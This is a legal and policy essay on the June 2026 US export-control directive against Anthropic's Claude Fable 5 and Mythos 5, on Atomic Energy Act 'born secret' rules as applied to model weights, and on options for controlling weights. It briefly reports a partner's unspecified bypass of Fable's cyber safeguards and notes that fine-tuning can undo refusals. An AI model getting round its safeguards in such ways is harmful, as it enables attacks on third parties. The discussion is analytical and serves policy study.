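### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

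Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", including deemed exports. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

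Mayer Brown identifies two legal provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

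Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce sends these letters privately and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. An order covering every foreign person was unprecedented.

The letter applied to the two models as a whole. According to Mayer Brown, it did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. It also did not identify a controlled document or design in the weights. The Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

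On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

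The sequence suggests that the government was regulating who could use the models and under what safeguards, not what information the weights contained. On June 26 it gave selected users access to the version with fewer safeguards while still restricting the version with more. Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, but it announced no change to the underlying model. The same weights apparently needed a license on June 29 but not on July 1.

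Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the final letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

### The government's reasons

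Much of the government's public explanation came from officials' remarks, not from the letter. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors.

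In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. The company said the technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

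These tests are good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't show that every other way around the safeguards would be equally harmless, which may have been the government's larger concern. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders compare the two positions.

### The dispute over legal authority

Commerce has a reasonable argument that the weights were subject to its rules. The EAR apply to all US-origin items, wherever they are and whether or not they appear on the control list, unless an exclusion covers them. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not need an entry such as 4E091, which it was not enforcing at the time, to require a license for the weights.

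The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion because its software was widely available. This seems doubtful for a closed-weight model like Fable 5, because people could buy access to it but couldn't get a copy of the weights.

Mayer Brown also finds that public reports of the models' abilities provide some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services. The government could add that a user in a friendly country might be working for a hostile country's intelligence service, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to get around. This is a practical argument for a broad order, but section 744.22 is about particular countries and users, and the letter covered people with no known connection to any of them.

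The government's weakest point is its use of the word "export". Rozenshtein, who finds the legal framework plausible on its face, distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on all access to the running model. A rule about the weights would fit the EAR best but would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. A rule about outputs would fit the EAR if particular answers contained controlled technology. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users, and even then, whether remote use is an export is far from clear.

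This order is hard to justify on the basis of outputs. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models rather than any category of output, and that users could at most potentially access outputs the model has not yet generated. Mayer Brown considers a narrower reading, in which BIS sought to address dangerous cyber outputs without claiming authority over AI models in general. That reading would explain the order's purpose better than its wording.

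Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays where it is. If access by a foreign national were a deemed export, an export could occur even when both the user and the server were in the United States. For example, a French student's use of a chatbot in Boston would count as an export to France.

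Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the order in a letter to Lutnick dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked him for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

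Kessler later told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. That explanation addresses the power in section 744.22(b), but it less clearly answers the question about emerging technologies, because the letter also cited section 4817, which has its own procedure.

Commerce could have considered other legal routes. The Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but those sanctions rest on a different statute, which limits controls on informational materials. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control-list entry with technical criteria. Every developer would then know which models the government was concerned about.

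### Copying a model through its answers

The government could cite distillation to argue that providing access to a model is equivalent to releasing the technology. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The argument would be that enough queries let a rival reproduce much of what the original model can do. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have obtained some of its models' abilities this way.

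The Harvard Law Review presents this as an argument Commerce might make and gives two replies. First, the possibility that someone will distill a model is only potential access, which BIS has said is not release. Second, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it with much effort. It would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release for models but not for programs.

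The comparison with object code is persuasive for foreign users inside the United States. It is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The better argument about these users is that the developer sends them neither the program nor the weights.

A single answer can reveal at most a tiny fraction of a model's weights. In Llama 3.1, a token carries no more than 17 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,500 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. Even if every bit of every answer revealed a new bit of the weights, it would take about 130 million such answers to reveal the whole file.

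A rival does not need the exact weights, however. Through distillation, it could train a useful imitation on far fewer of the model's answers than it would need to recover the weights, copying what the model can do without copying the file. The possibility of distillation supports the government's view that access can transfer something valuable, but it does not make every prompt a release of the weights. It better justifies restricting users who send suspiciously large numbers of queries than banning someone who asks a single question.

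### The lawsuit and the bill on remote access

A lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers might have tested the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

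Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI systems without warning, evidence or process. No court decided that question or whether a prompt can be an export.

The government has not abandoned the theory behind the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, and also expected more rules on releasing advanced models. The later chip rule that rescinded 4E091 restricts chip exports to certain data centers, so it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

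Congress had been considering a bill to address the question more directly since before the dispute. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) noted that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports at the time. The bill then went to the Senate, which already had a companion bill. Senator Dave McCormick's office had announced it in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which stated that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

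Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. Mayer Brown makes this argument, and Rozenshtein writes that the House passed the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of online software. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency arguably already has. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

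The bill would remove much of the uncertainty about prompts. According to CongressDocket's summary, it defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. BIS would no longer have to show that an answer revealed the weights. The definition could also cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia. However, the bill concerns access to items already under US jurisdiction, so it would not decide whether a model's weights contain controlled information.

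## Nuclear weapons information and the Atomic Energy Act

Export controls generally exempt published information, but US law treats information on nuclear weapons as secret until the government releases it.

According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a program for restricting information, and its 1954 successor was the only other one when Quist wrote. Physicists in the United States, Leo Szilard among the first, had already withheld several papers on nuclear fission in 1940 without any government order. Quist thinks the German nuclear program might have developed quite differently if its scientists had read one of them.

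### What counts as Restricted Data

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces the Act's definition of the term, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has removed from the category. Removed data does not always become public, because some of it moves to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

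The definition does not depend on who produced the information, where it came from or whether anyone has marked it secret. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in the law column *‘Born Classified’* that under this theory the government need not show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders and begins when an official decides that particular information needs protection. It mostly does not cover private research. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes the order then in force, which barred the government from classifying the results of private research unless they revealed secrets the researcher had been given or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in them.

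| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an official act first? | Yes | Not under the Act's definition | Only to put the item on a control list |
| Can it cover private work that used no government secrets? | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| Does publication end the control? | Not automatically | Not automatically | Generally yes |

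The Energy Department's rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), found at Part 1045 in the Code of Federal Regulations, is less absolute than the phrase "born secret" suggests. New information that fits the definition is only presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification decides. The Director must consider, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and what it would contribute to public debate. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director can't classify the information. The rule presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are not.

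Part 1045 has a special procedure for information that private persons produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it as Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details.

An AI company working on its own account could argue that nothing in its model is Restricted Data until the Secretary signs such a document. The government could reply that the Act's definition doesn't require a signature and that a regulation can't narrow a statute. The company's argument seems better as a defense against punishment than as a reason to ignore the Act, since the Secretary could sign at any time.

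Part 1045 may change. In *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the Department of Energy proposed expiry dates for it and many other regulations. The department later withdrew the version that would have taken effect directly, but an ordinary proposal was still pending in July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, the Act's broad definition would still apply, without the procedures that now limit its use.

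### Public sources and secret combinations

Under Part 1045, a leak doesn't declassify Restricted Data, although a sufficiently authoritative leak may lead the department to consider declassification. According to the rule, the open literature may also contain information that is still classified. People with access to Restricted Data who copy such material into a new document must have the document reviewed, and they must not confirm whether a published claim is classified or accurate.

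A developer that trained only on open websites would therefore have a much weaker defense under the Atomic Energy Act than under the EAR. It could still argue that the information is too widely known to deserve protection, but the government would decide whether to accept that argument.

Under Part 1045, public facts can also become controlled when somebody combines them, a possibility that export law leaves open. This can happen in two ways. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts together make a classified statement. For example, one public notice might place a code-named project at a certain laboratory, and another might state what that laboratory is building. Together they reveal what the code name stands for. In classification by compilation, many unclassified pieces of information become classified because of their selection, arrangement or completeness.

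Both descriptions fit language models. Models can infer a fact from documents that each give only part of it, as the experiment with the hidden city showed. A training set is also a compilation. Most training sets are too indiscriminate to count as a careful selection, but a developer that gathered every document on a sensitive nuclear subject, even to delete them, might create a collection more sensitive than any single document in it.

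### The offences and the power to seek an injunction

The table summarizes the main provisions in the U.S. Code. Each offence requires a particular state of mind, and none covers possession of Restricted Data alone.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it or has access to it | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
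| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it or has access to it | Reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Current and former officials, service members, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

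The last offence, in a separate section of the U.S. Code, is the easiest to prove because it requires no expectation of harm. It would apply to an AI company that trained models under a government contract, but not to a company with no such connection.

Under another section of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to. The Act has the Atomic Energy Commission first judge whether a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The Commission's powers now belong to the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

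### United States v. The Progressive

The best-known use of this power was against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Energy Department an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Morland wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb gave the public a false sense of security, and said that all of his information came from unclassified sources.

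Two department officials concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" and that the court should compare the article's practical effect with that of earlier disclosures.

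Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He found that the article contained concepts that were not public, and that it was more complete and accurate than anything already published. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and separating relevant from irrelevant information. As an example of what such skill can achieve, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

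Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build a bomb at home, because building one would take a large industrial base and many scientists. Whether information could speed up a weapons program is a useful standard for AI models too, because a model's answers might save a program time even if they fall well short of complete instructions.

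The magazine relied on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren found that case different because the documents were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why publication would harm national security, and no specific statute applied. He also reasoned that a mistaken injunction would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct it, while wrongly refusing one might contribute to a nuclear war.

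The injunction soon became pointless. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the information. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. The government abandoned the case after another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that revealed the secret. The decision of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), consists of the word "Dismissed". *The Progressive* published the article that November.

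Warren decided only that the government was likely to win, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. His ruling does not bind other judges, although they may find it persuasive. It does show that at least one court was willing to treat a new synthesis, made partly from public sources, as Restricted Data.

### Can open weights be "born secret"?

Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that there is a high chance a model would be communicating Restricted Data if it produced instructions for a nuclear weapon, even if it had assembled them from public sources. They suggest that an open-weight model might itself be born secret, from the moment training encoded the information, if the public could retrieve that information from the weights. If a developer could prevent the model from revealing it, for example with filters on a closed-weight model, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

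This commentary by a Princeton graduate student and a professor with a law degree is not official policy. Part 1045 does not mention AI models, but its general definitions, still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, give Zhang and Henderson some support. They define "information" as facts, data or knowledge, as distinct from the medium that holds them, and "classified matter" as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. A weights file could meet the second definition by revealing classified information, even if it stored no text from a classified document.

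The definitions fit less well with the distinction between open and closed models. Adding a filter does not change the weights behind it, just as locking a document in a safe does not declassify it. If a file contains Restricted Data when its developer publishes it, it already contained that data on the developer's own server. Openness is more relevant to whether the developer has communicated the information than to whether the weights contain it.

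Training a model probably isn't communication under the Act if the developer keeps the weights private. The Act punishes someone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data to a person, and that developer has not yet passed anything to anybody. Publishing the weights is different, because Warren held that printing an article in a magazine was communication, and posting a file for anyone to download is very similar.

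The Atomic Energy Act also covers transmitting an object "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, so sending such data in a sealed envelope could be covered even if nobody reads it. The law's list of such objects includes a "model", although its drafters must have meant a physical one. The developer might argue that nobody learns a secret by looking at billions of numbers, but that argument works better under the EAR, where release requires that an inspection reveal the technology.

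All this assumes that the weights already contain the information, rather than the model working it out when asked. Zhang and Henderson recognize this problem and want the government to test separately whether open-weight models contain nuclear information and whether AI systems could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools.

#### The developer's knowledge

Few developers would intend to injure the United States, so the most relevant offence is communicating data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country. Zhang and Henderson argue that this may be easy to prove. They think Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind largely from the danger of the information, and they note that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that such risks were substantially closer than a year before.

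The comparison with *The Progressive* is limited because officials had told its editors, by telephone and in person, that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A company that has received no such warning and can't recognize a correct weapon design knows much less. A general statement that future models might be dangerous does not amount to a reason to believe that someone will use particular data in a particular file.

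Warren was also generous to the government on this point. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or give an advantage, but he found reason to believe that disclosure "would" do so, without identifying who would use the data. The government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to succeed. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

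Zhang and Henderson's argument also implies that a developer that tests its model carefully and reports worrying results gives prosecutors better evidence than one that never tests. If the government wants companies to test, it would need to assure them that it won't use their results against them.

#### Secret parts and downloaded copies

Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret. Part 1045 lets officials mark individual paragraphs of a paper report, or move the secret ones into a classified appendix, if they can reasonably separate those parts from the rest. People generally cannot separate a model's weights this way. If the information were secret by compilation, the rule would not allow marking by parts at all. An official who found Restricted Data in an ordinary model would therefore probably have to treat the whole file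 as classified. The experimental models with a removable nuclear physics module are a possible exception, since the module could serve as the classified appendix.

Copies that people had already downloaded would still be Restricted Data, because unauthorized release does not declassify anything. But most people holding them would have committed no crime. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and people who download a general chatbot normally have no such intent. Sharing the file could become a crime once they had reason to believe it would cause harm, and a public warning might give them that reason.

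Such a warning would tell people that a certain open-weight model contained Restricted Data, and so where to find it. Officials refuse to comment on suspected secrets in the open literature for the same reason. The required notice could omit the model's name, but then people with copies would not know to stop sharing them. An injunction against the developer could not retrieve copies already distributed, just as an injunction against *The Progressive* could not stop other newspapers from publishing.

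Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and help developers test models before release. The Energy Department arguably already has a review procedure. Under Part 1045, anyone who intends to publish matter that potentially contains Restricted Data must have the department review it first. Read literally, this rule could cover an open-weight model with advanced knowledge of nuclear weapons. However, it does not specify how likely matter must be to contain Restricted Data before a review is required.

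They also doubt whether controlling information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and they write that the government classified his work. They suggest that if an ordinary user could soon get similar help from a model, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps in building a weapon. Phillips had drawn the same conclusion and called for tighter control of plutonium.

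#### Free speech and model weights

An injunction against a developer would raise the free-speech question that the appeals court never decided in *The Progressive*. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. The argument relies partly on *Bernstein*, an encryption software case in which an appeals court distinguished source code from object code. *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent, and the paper acknowledges that the law on software as speech is unsettled.

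If they are right, the government could restrict weights more easily than a magazine article containing the same facts, though published research would still have strong protection. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect courts to allow such secrecy only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law. Their proposal concerns research into more powerful AI, so it would apply even if the research contained nothing about nuclear weapons.

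### Government tests for nuclear risk

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that in April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give people dangerous nuclear information. The agency later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the test was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment.

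Anthropic did not publish the results because they were sensitive, though it planned to share what it learned with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The tests show that the government took the risk seriously, but without the results, they give outsiders no evidence of what nuclear information the models contained. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA on a classifier that distinguishes harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Such a classifier limits what users can get from a closed-weight service without removing information from the weights.

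### Models run on or trained on classified data

Running a model on secret documents does not change its weights, so the secrets are only in the prompt, the answer and any records of the conversation. Anthropic continued to offer Claude to the public while the NNSA tested it in a top secret environment.

Training on secret documents changes a model's weights, which makes their status much harder to determine. No published US rule covers how to classify the resulting file, and the Pentagon's 2026 plan to let companies train models on classified data has not produced one. For nuclear information, however, the general provisions of Part 1045 give fairly clear reason for caution. They cover new matter in which somebody has "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" information from a classified source. A model that had learned a secret report's findings, even in different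 wording, could easily fit that description.

Anyone holding matter that may contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest classification level it might contain until a trained official has reviewed it. A laboratory that trained a model on Restricted Data would therefore have to treat the weights as classified until that review. The reviewer could then find that the weights contain nothing classified, but would have to rely on tests. Failing to extract secret information does not prove that the weights do not contain it, so a cautious reviewer might never approve their release.

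This reasoning applies to models trained on known secrets. It does not mean that every model with some knowledge of physics needs the same protection, because an ordinary developer has no classified source document and Part 1045 presumes that basic science is unclassified.

### Civil nuclear technology

The Energy Department separately controls exports of unclassified technology for civil nuclear activities, such as designing reactors and processing their fuel, under its Part 810 rules. These rules also derive from the Atomic Energy Act, but they are much closer to export control than to the law on Restricted Data. Companies can share technology with many countries under a general authorization but need specific approval for others. Public information and the results of fundamental research are exempt.

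Part 810 covers assistance, such as training and consulting, as well as technical data, whereas the EAR generally do not control services as such. Part 810's coverage of assistance may matter for closed-weight models, because a chatbot that guides a foreign engineer through an unpublished reactor design looks more like a consultant than a document. It is unclear whether the Energy Department would regard a chatbot's answers as the developer's assistance.

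The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, publishes guidelines for exports of nuclear and related dual-use items. The guidelines also cover technology for those items, except basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Each member applies them through its own export rules, as with the Wassenaar lists. A general model trained on public text would normally fall outside the guidelines for the same reasons, but a model built to operate a listed enrichment plant might well need a license.

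## Should weights trained on dual-use material be treated as that material?

A government that wanted one rule for weights trained on dual-use material would have four main options. It could give the weights the same legal status as the training data, control them if people can extract controlled information from them, control them if the model reaches a certain level in tests of dangerous abilities, or regulate who uses the model and for what, rather than the weights themselves. Existing laws contain versions of all four, but each applies only to some models.

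### Four possible rules

An inheritance rule would give weights the same status as the most sensitive document in their training data. The US rules on Restricted Data come closest to this, because they cover new material that restates a classified source in any form. The Pentagon's plan to train models on secret documents follows similar reasoning. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, it would train copies of AI models in a data center approved for classified projects, keeping the secrets out of the versions the public uses. *Mind the Gap* (2024) extends the concern about training data to ordinary commercial models. It argues that policymakers have concentrated on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and overlooked the personal data in these models, which could be used for military surveillance and target lists.

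An extractability rule would consider what people can get out of a model, in any wording, rather than what went into it. It resembles the functional test in copyright and the European test of whether someone is reasonably likely to obtain personal data from a model. Zhang and Henderson's suggestion about nuclear secrets in open weights is another version. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, apply the idea to a model's answers, arguing that if a public model gave controlled biological information to foreign citizens, the developer or the company running the model could be responsible for a deemed export.

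A capability rule would control any model that performs well enough in certain tests. The former US entry for weights, 4E091, used computation as a rough substitute for such tests. An executive order of June 2, 2026, comes closer to a capability rule because it provides for benchmarks to identify models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days to review these models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that the government had not published the criteria by late June. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes an earlier bill that would have given BIS authority over exports of "covered AI systems."

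Mark and Scher analyze a mandatory version, which they call approval regulation. A developer would have to show that its model was safe before the government let it train the model, sell access to it or release the weights, much as aircraft makers and drug companies must do for their products. An article in Just Security proposes judging open models one by one, because export controls on all of them would destroy open access without doing much about misuse inside the United States.

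An end-use rule would regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Catch-all export controls already work this way. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for focusing on conduct, noting that the US government's recent complaints, by its own account, concerned fraudulent access to models and smuggled chips, not open weights. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) recommends focusing in the long run on the other things a person needs to turn an AI capability into a harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common.

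### Three models under the four rules

The rules give different results for the same models. Suppose there are three models. The first is small and weak but has memorized a controlled manual. The second is much stronger and learned only from public documents, but it can combine them into an unpublished method for making a controlled item. The third is also strong, but its developer removed documents on the hazardous subject before training, and it does little better than guessing in tests on that subject.

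| Rule | Memorized a controlled document | Synthesizes public facts | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled, unless the filter missed a controlled document |
| Extractability | Controlled if a recipient could realistically obtain the text | Controlled if it can supply the method | Probably not controlled |
| Capability | Probably not controlled | Controlled if it passes the threshold | Not controlled on account of that subject |
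| End use | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

Inheritance covers far too much when the training data comes from the web. Suppose that one web document in a billion contains controlled text that somebody posted without permission, and that a developer trains on five billion documents chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is controlled is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(5 × 10⁹) ≈ 99.3%

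Nearly every large model would then be a controlled item, including the many that were trained on the document once and retained nothing of it. The rule would not cover the synthesizing model, which may be the most dangerous of the three. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a model trained on another model's outputs. If the new model inherits the old one's status, the control could spread to much of the industry. If it doesn't, a company could escape the control by training a copy.

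These problems mostly disappear when an agency deliberately trains a model on a known set of secrets. The agency has a list of the documents, already works in a secure building and has no plans to publish the weights, so treating them as secret is a relatively small burden.

A rule based on extractability would match the danger better. It would cover anything the model can supply, so an official would not have to find out whether the synthesizing model worked out the method during training or only when asked. But the rule could easily cover too much, since a model can recite many harmless facts from textbooks on weapons-related subjects. It would need an exemption for whatever people could find as easily without the model. It would also cover too little whenever testers failed to find something, and, as in copyright, a better prompt could change a file's status. Testing would be a heavy burden,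 since a developer would need specialists for every sensitive item on the control lists.

A capability rule needs fewer tests, because the government can choose a handful of dangerous tasks to test. It also gives developers a reason to filter training data, which 4E091 did not. However, a test of biological skill can't easily distinguish a model that would help an attacker from one that would help a vaccine laboratory, so the rule would restrict both. It would also not cover the weak model with the manual, even though the manual might be all a foreign engineer wants from that model.

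For open weights, the developer would also have to estimate what the model could do after other people modified it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, argues that capabilities spread mostly through fine-tuning and deployment, which controls on creating models do not cover. The filtered model might pass at release and fail after someone trained it on the missing subject, though filtering would at least make that training expensive.

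End-use controls work only if somebody can check the user, and nobody checks people who download a file from a public website. The developer of a closed-weight model can check its users, but not always well, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Some proposals combine the last two rules. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would sort specialized biological tools by risk, then set criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. An official could then leave low-risk tools open and reserve the strictest checks for the few that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. The system depends on somebody controlling access, so it suits hosted tools much better than published weights.

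### The case for control

The main argument for controlling weights is that nobody can undo an open release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off, add a classifier and switch it back on. If the company had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using the model without the classifier.

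Someone who downloads a model can also run it without the developer's filters, and further training can undo refusals or bring back suppressed knowledge. Mark and Scher argue that an open model with dangerous abilities would therefore remove some of the practical limits on what malicious people can do. This argument is weaker for a model whose training data was filtered, because it lacks much of the hazardous information.

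Sytsma's economic model helps explain what control could achieve. Once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so more and more people find it worth acquiring. Controls raise that cost and so delay them. For example, if the cost halves every h years and a control multiplies it by k, anyone who could not yet afford the capability has to wait longer by

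delay = h × log₂ k

If the cost halves every year, a control that doubles it causes a one-year delay, and a control that raises it tenfold causes a delay of about 3.3 years. Publishing the weights immediately ends this delay because it reduces the cost of acquiring the model to almost nothing. Each further year of delay requires doubling the cost again, so Sytsma expects controls to delay access but not prevent it permanently. He recommends using the time to build defenses.

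A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, which is a good reason to test the model first. This supports a short delay better than a permanent ban. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, from Tech Policy Press, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, favors technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society.

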